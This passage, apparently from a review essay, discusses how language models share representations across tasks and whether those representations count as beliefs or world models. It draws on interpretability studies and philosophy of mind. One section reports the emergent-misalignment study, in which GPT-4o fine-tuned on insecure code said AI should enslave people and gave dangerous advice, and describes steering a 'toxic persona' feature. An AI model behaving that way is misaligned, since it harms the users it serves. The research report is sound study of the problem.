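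Berglund and colleagues note that the reversal curse also disappears when the fact is in the prompt, so a model that reads "A is B" there can infer "B is A." In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues used matched data to compare learning from the prompt with learning by fine-tuning, and found that models generally used information more flexibly when they read it in the prompt. Adding the model's own inferences from the prompt to the fine-tuning data reduced the difference.

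A likely reason is that a fact in the prompt is present in the model's activations. Later positions can attend to either name in the sentence, and the model can apply what it learned in training about how statements relate to one another. A fact learned by fine-tuning exists only as a change in some weights, and it has no effect until an input activates those weights. A model can therefore use a fact across tasks when it appears in the prompt, yet fail to do so after learning the same fact by fine-tuning.

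### Orbits without gravity

A network may also learn a task very well and then make little use of what it learned when learning a related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

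The motion follows from Newton's laws, so a network that had learned them should easily learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that looked up the most similar examples did well with the same amount of data when given the true positions, velocities and masses. Those few examples were therefore enough to learn the task, but the transformer didn't generalise as though it had the positions, velocities and masses in a convenient form.

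The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in thousands of systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the best description of the network's answers was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally meaningless. This part of the test is harsher than it looks, because a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. The researchers gave the network two true values from each test system to make up for this, but it would have had to remember them. The first test avoids the problem, since it used forces scaled to a common maximum within each system.

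Vafa and colleagues also built a test that doesn't depend on any one new task. They fine-tune a network many times on small invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state, such as the position on an Othello board, and then measure two things:

- respecting state: how often two inputs with the same state get the same answer
- distinguishing state: how often two inputs with different states get different answers

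A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, where 1 is perfect. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Four other kinds of network improved on the first measure after Othello training but got worse on the second.

This result is surprising because the game provided the best-known example of a board representation that can be decoded from a network and that causally affects its output. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks may have kept mainly what the original task needed. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The networks also tended to give similar answers for different boards that allow the same moves. If this explanation is right, their representation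 of the board is partly output-tied.

A low score doesn't prove that a network lacks a representation of the board, though. Its activity also contains the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on 100 examples with arbitrary answers could easily use that order instead. The test shows what the network uses when it learns a new task, which may differ from what it uses to choose a move. Still, networks that scored better learned new tasks better, including judging which colour has more discs, so the measure has some practical value.

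Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network failed on orbits largely because of how it received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear estimate of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. It is hard to work out a force from distances this unclear.

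Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions it received and probed for two kinds of information.

| Positions the network can see | Forces (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done, which requires little use of forces. Its long-range predictions are more accurate than those of the network with the short history. So excellent predictions don't imply that a network represents the variable physicists would choose.

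The high figure for forces is less impressive than it sounds. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

A network that sees only two positions already has the first two terms, so it must compute something close to the acceleration to predict at all. The probe can combine the inputs with the prediction, so it should be able to recover the direction and strength of the pull. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their network on a new task, so it remains unknown whether a network with decodable forces would pass the test that the first network failed.

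### When a narrow lesson spreads

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found the opposite problem in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave people, gave dangerous advice and praised tyrants. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were like this, compared with none of the original model's. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

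The content of the code can't fully explain the change. In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant provided the same code. A model trained on these examples showed no such change. The original training seems to have spread a disposition that fits its examples but not the control examples, something like a willingness to harm the user.

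Researchers at OpenAI later used sparse autoencoders to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that helps produce the effect. The feature was normally active on text by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. In a smaller open model, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues extracted a direction from one misaligned version and used it to remove much of the bad behaviour from versions trained on different data.

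These interventions come much closer to demonstrating sharing than the experiments on facts do. Training on one kind of output changed a variable that also affects many other kinds. The variable probably existed before fine-tuning, since amplifying it works in the original model. The disposition was already connected to every sort of conversation, so fine-tuning did not have to build it or those connections.

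*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, a method that deliberately uses the same kind of spread. The method follows from the claim that a model reasons with representations of things it might say. If so, changing what a model would say if interrupted in some situation should also change how it thinks there. The researchers took situations that call for ethical judgement, inserted an interruption that asks the model to reflect, and trained it to state ethical principles in reply. They did not train what it does without the interruption.

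The model's behaviour in the uninterrupted situations improved anyway. Its J-space in those situations now contained words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity", and when the researchers ablated these, most of the improvement disappeared. If the model's reports and actions relied on separate representations, the training should have made it talk about honesty when asked without changing its other behaviour.

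The architecture gives a reason to expect that training on the reflection would have some effect on behaviour elsewhere. A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so its activity before an interruption can't depend on whether the interruption comes. Training on the reflection can also adjust that earlier activity, just as ordinary training can make earlier activity useful for predicting later tokens. Any such change is then present when the conversation continues without an interruption. The result was not guaranteed, because the training could have changed only the activity after the interruption, which would have left behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

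The ablation is suggestive, but directions for "honest" and "ethical" might support good behaviour in any model. It would be useful as evidence for sharing mainly if compared with the same ablation in a model that never had this training. Training on ethical statements might also make a model better behaved in general, whether or not it has to reflect on the situation at hand.

### Why might dispositions spread further than facts?

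Nobody has established why, and the comparison is between very different experiments. One conjecture is that a disposition can change through a single adjustment to something that already exists. Suppose v is a direction that makes a model less honest in many situations. Training can add a little of v to the activity on every input:

h′ = h + v

Learning a new fact requires a change to the network that applies only when a particular name appears and that produces one particular answer. No existing direction represents "Daphne Barrington directed this film", so the network has to build the link, and it does so where the training examples require it.

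Training on each of the 6,000 insecure programs also favors the same shift in disposition, while a shortcut would have to handle each program separately or use some feature that separates code from everything else. In the calculation with z and s, this corresponds to a large a and a small b. For a single fact, by contrast, the shortcut may be just as easy to learn as the general solution. The celebrity result fits this conjecture, because a way of storing facts spread from one group of people to another, although no individual fact could have done so.

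But this division between facts and dispositions has exceptions. When the network learned Atlantis cities through angles, it could use them in its other tasks, and mixed training made most of the biographies usable. The disposition to write insecure code did not spread to other tasks when the user had asked for insecure code. Whether a change spreads may depend more on what the training data make easy to change than on whether the network is learning a fact or a disposition.

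The standards of success also differ. Many different answers can count as misaligned, but the question of who directed "A Journey Through Time" has only one correct answer. Researchers describe a change as broad when 20% of a model's answers to unrelated questions are misaligned, whereas a model that answered 20% of reversed questions correctly would still get most of them wrong.

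## Would a shared representation count as a belief or a world model?

Both shared and output-tied representations can count as world models under the most precise definition available. Belief is a harder standard to meet. Philosophers disagree about whether belief requires any particular internal representation, and those who think it does usually require more than a state that several tasks use.

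The vector for France could at most be part of a belief, such as the belief that a passage is about France, because the vector alone can't be true or false. When researchers replace it with the vector for China and several answers change, they show that several tasks use one concept, but not whether the model believes anything.

### Beliefs that combine with anything

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, contrasts beliefs with "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, an experiment by Béla Julesz, each eye saw a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots, but in one copy a section was shifted sideways. People saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, and couldn't say why. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but it would be odd to say these people believed anything about the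 positions of dots on their retinas.

Stich gives two reasons for this intuition. People can normally report their beliefs, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone reach almost any other, given suitable additional beliefs. The visual state leads only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other things in view. It also has few causes. Someone could come to believe that the dots were displaced by reading an instrument or trusting a friend, but neither would put their visual system into the state that produces the impression of depth.

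His example from grammar shows that two states can have the same content even when only one is a belief. Suppose a linguist's brain uses a grammatical rule, r, whenever she speaks, and she comes to believe that if r is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes r, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If her brain only uses r for speech, she won't draw that conclusion, even though the information is in her head.

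This is a much stronger condition than sharing. In the hub network, two tasks read the country vector, but the network can't combine it with new information, as a language model might. For example, a prompt could describe France without naming it and add an arbitrary rule that the password is "tulip" if the country is France and "anvil" if it is China. If swapping France for China inside the model changed the password, the model would have used the country representation in an inference that probably didn't appear in its training data. The arithmetic swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are modest evidence of this ability, because the model applied the rest of the sum to whatever number the researchers inserted.

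Gareth Evans proposed a related condition, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F and that b is G, they must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F, as long as those combinations make sense. A person who can think that the kettle is hot and the bath is empty can also think that the kettle is empty and the bath is hot. If they couldn't, we would doubt that their thoughts contained separate ideas of the kettle and of being hot.

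A network could satisfy something like Evans's condition, which concerns how the parts of a thought recombine, without satisfying Stich's, which concerns what a whole belief can lead to. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that Othello-GPT can predict the permissible moves even on boards that no legal game could produce. Its representation of the board therefore recombines squares and colours quite freely, but the network uses it only to predict moves.

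### Signals that describe and direct at once

A shopper can use a grocery list as instructions for what to buy or as an inventory of what is already in the bag. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is instructions and in the list when it is an inventory. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) takes this example from Elizabeth Anscombe and calls the instructions directive and the inventory descriptive. She argues that some representations, which she calls pushmi-pullyu, are both at once.

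Millikan's main example is a hen's food call, which means roughly "here's food now" and also "come here now and eat". The call directly causes the chicks to come, presumably without their forming a belief about food, consulting their desire to eat and working out what to do. Millikan thinks danger signals, such as a rabbit's thump, probably work the same way, both reporting the danger and triggering the escape.

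A purely descriptive representation is more versatile than one that both describes and directs, but it is useless to an animal that can't combine it with a goal. Millikan therefore regards the combined kind as more primitive, and not as a description with an instruction attached. She applies this even to maps. Some evidence suggests that a honeybee's dance leads other bees to mark the location of nectar on an internal map. Millikan argues that if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to that location, the mark itself both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee there.

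The bee's map is a useful comparison for output-tied representations in networks. The code that guides line breaks in Sonnet 4.5 might mean both "this line is 46 characters long" and "a break is due soon". On Millikan's account, such a state can still represent something and be wrong, just as a hen's food call can be wrong when there is no food. But it lacks a description that the system can use for other purposes.

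Her account also requires that representations, or the mechanisms that produce and use them, have functions, which in animals come from natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the same role, because it favours weights that reduce the network's errors. If they are right, the lack of an evolutionary history doesn't prevent a network from having representations of either kind.

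### Four criteria for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, try to turn ideas like these into something researchers can measure. They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, and that the model uses to decide what to write. They propose four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tag is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer |
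| Coherence | The tags are consistent with one another, survive rewording and extend to sentences with "and", "or" and "not" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the tag works across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the tag as it would on a belief when producing its output |

Accuracy and coherence can't identify beliefs by themselves. On settled questions, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" nearly always coincide, so a probe could track either one and be accurate. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't treat "even" and "odd" as both true. However, "believed by most Westerners" is fairly coherent too, so a coherence test may not distinguish it from "true" either.

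Uniformity is a version of the philosophers' demand for generality that researchers can test with a probe. For example, a researcher can fit a probe on statements about cities and apply it unchanged to statements about numbers. The direction the probe finds must also mean the same thing in both domains. If it points towards truth for cities but towards falsehood for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of storing truth.

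Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an intervention. In one hypothetical example, a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asks the model what to take on a rainy walk. If it switches from recommending an umbrella to recommending a newspaper, it was probably using the belief. This is a better test than asking whether the sentence about umbrellas is true, because the model has to combine the belief with the user's wish to stay dry.

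A belief is also harder to interpret than a representation tied to a particular output. If a researcher changes the internal representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Changing a belief doesn't allow such a simple prediction, because the effects depend on what else the system is doing. For example, accurate beliefs help both a truthful system and a deceptive one, but the two systems say different things.

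To show that a representation of truth is shared across tasks, a researcher would need to find one direction that passes the tests of both uniformity and use in several kinds of task. Without that evidence, the direction could separate true from false statements on every subject but affect only whether the model answers "TRUE", or the model could use it properly in recommendations and nowhere else. The existing experiments on truth directions don't provide this evidence.

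Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four criteria as matters of degree. People aren't perfectly coherent, but their beliefs still explain much of what they do. For uniformity, one extreme is a single direction that represents truth for every sentence, and the other is no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be somewhere in between, which fits the mixed results from truth probes.

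They also have a practical reason, since they want a concept of belief that helps people interpret models. How uniform a representation looks therefore depends partly on the available tools. For example, a model may compute the truth of "A and B" in a later layer than the truth of A. A probe fixed at one layer would miss this, but a method that could predict the right layer would work for both sentences. Awkwardly, a network's states could then become more belief-like because researchers had found a better way to read them. That seems acceptable for a measurement standard, but less so for an account of what belief is.

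### Belief without a single internal state

Some philosophers don't think belief depends on an internal tag at all. On a dispositional view, someone believes that it is raining if they are disposed to act as though it is, for instance by taking an umbrella when they want to stay dry. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss both this view and interpretationism, according to which a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Neither view requires a separate internal state for each belief.

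On these views, the hub network and the two-path network would not differ in what they believe about France, because they give the same answer to every question, though sharing would still matter to engineers. But dispositions can include what a system would do after learning something new. If someone teaches both networks a nickname for France using only questions about capitals, the hub network is more likely to use the nickname correctly in questions about languages. A dispositionalist who counts this as part of believing has a reason to care about internal organisation, but only because of its effects on behaviour.

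Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. They find some evidence of such dispositions in coding agents, which divide a goal into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

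They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or the model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case contradictory answers would be evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. Both replies seem a little too easy without independent evidence, since one or the other could explain almost any inconsistency. An internal representation that stayed the same while the answers changed would support the second reply.

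Instability is also a problem for people who identify beliefs with internal representations. A state that guides the answer to one wording of a question but not another may not play the role a belief must play. Goldstein and Levinstein still think this approach will make the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

### Measuring two beliefs in competition

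Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried to measure a model's beliefs as it reasons. They were testing for one possible indicator of consciousness in AI from a longer list, but don't claim to have tested for consciousness itself. A typical prompt states that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, then asks what the capital of France is. The model reasons in writing before giving a final answer. The researchers treat the internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs.

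To see which one is stronger, they take an internal state h from the model's reasoning and insert it into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The model then continues the text. They repeat this with the state inserted at several layers, and give it a score ψ of 1 if "Paris" appears in any continuation and 0 otherwise. The dominance of Paris is

BD(Paris) = average of ψ(h, Paris) over every layer and every generated token

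Suppose a model has 80 layers and generates 100 tokens, which gives 8,000 states. If the method finds Paris in 2,400 of them and New York in 1,600, their scores are 0.3 and 0.2, so Paris scores 0.1 higher.

In Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, the difference between the scores changed with the prompt, for example when the researchers attributed the false claim to a more or less reliable source. This difference also predicted the final answer. Amplifying one of the two representations steered the answer towards it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

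The interventions are good evidence that these representations affect the answer, but it is more doubtful that they are beliefs. A model can represent New York strongly while writing about the user's mistake. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over the whole text to reduce the influence of brief mentions, but a model can also discuss a claim at length without accepting it. Some of their prompts also tell the model to treat the user as authoritative. A model that then answers "New York" may be following instructions, which a person could also do without changing their mind about France.

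The final answer also names one of the two candidates, so the experiment can't distinguish a belief about the capital from preparation to say a particular word. The researchers could help tell these apart by strengthening the New York candidate and then asking which river runs through the capital of France. If the model had come to believe that New York is the capital, it should name the Hudson, or at least stop naming the Seine.

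### What a world model requires

Li and colleagues define a world model without using the concept of belief. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of a living room, w, into an image α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activations, and the second part, f₂, turns those into commands for the motors. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g such that

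g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In other words, a simple probe can read the position from the activations. Both g and φ have to be simple, because otherwise almost any network would contain a model of almost anything.

This definition doesn't require the network to use the floor plan, so Li and colleagues add causal use as a separate condition. Let z be the activations and let h pick out one aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left. The world model is causal if some function φ₂ gives

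h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

so that the position on the floor plan determines whether the robot turns. They also call a world model "emergent" if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to report its position would therefore not have an emergent model of its position, because the task itself demands one.

None of these conditions requires more than one task. The floor plan could be a causal, emergent world model even if the robot used it only to steer. The representation Sonnet 4.5 uses for line breaks could plausibly qualify too, since a single next token doesn't reveal how long the line is. Li and colleagues also allow for "local" world models that work only in some contexts, and speculate that these may be the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

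We could define a shared world model by requiring the same g to satisfy the causal equation for two different aspects of the output. This definition would work only if the equation also held for activations that researchers had edited. In the two-path network, p and q are both +1 for France and −1 for China, so p predicts the language perfectly on ordinary inputs, even though the network computes the language from q. The equation fails only when someone changes p or q alone. Li and colleagues recommend testing the equation on activations that no input produces, which is essential for a claim about sharing.

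### Can a state with only one use be a belief?

The argument against output-tied beliefs is that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to support new conclusions, which a state that affects only one kind of output can't do.

Human skill suggests that some beliefs serve only one activity. Many fluent typists can't say which letter is to the right of F without moving their fingers, but they rely on this information whenever they type. If they know where G is, and knowing something involves believing it, then they have a belief that they seem to use only for typing.

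A defender of Stich could reply that the typist has no belief about G until she moves her fingers and notices where they go. Stich says something similar about an experiment by E. H. Hess, in which men found one of two nearly identical portraits more attractive because someone had enlarged its pupils. Most couldn't identify any difference. If a researcher had asked about the pupils, some might have noticed the difference, but on Stich's account the question would have caused them to form a new belief rather than revealed an old one.

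*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* challenges the contrast behind this reply. The paper argues that philosophers tend to overestimate the sophistication of states people can put into words and underestimate that of non-verbal states. Both kinds only partly meet standards such as inferential integration, so the paper considers them equally good candidates for belief. For example, someone may sincerely say that a glass floor is safe and still refuse to step on it, so even states people can put into words don't guide everything they do.

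The typist is a weaker counterexample than she appears, because people can use knowledge in many ways even when they can't report it. A baker may be unable to explain how she can tell that dough is ready, but she can use what she feels to decide whether to add flour, delay the oven or warn a colleague that the batch will fail. Cases like hers suggest that people can have beliefs they can't report, but they don't show that a belief can have only one use.

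A language model's reports are outputs too, so an internal state used only to report a line's length would still be tied to a particular output.
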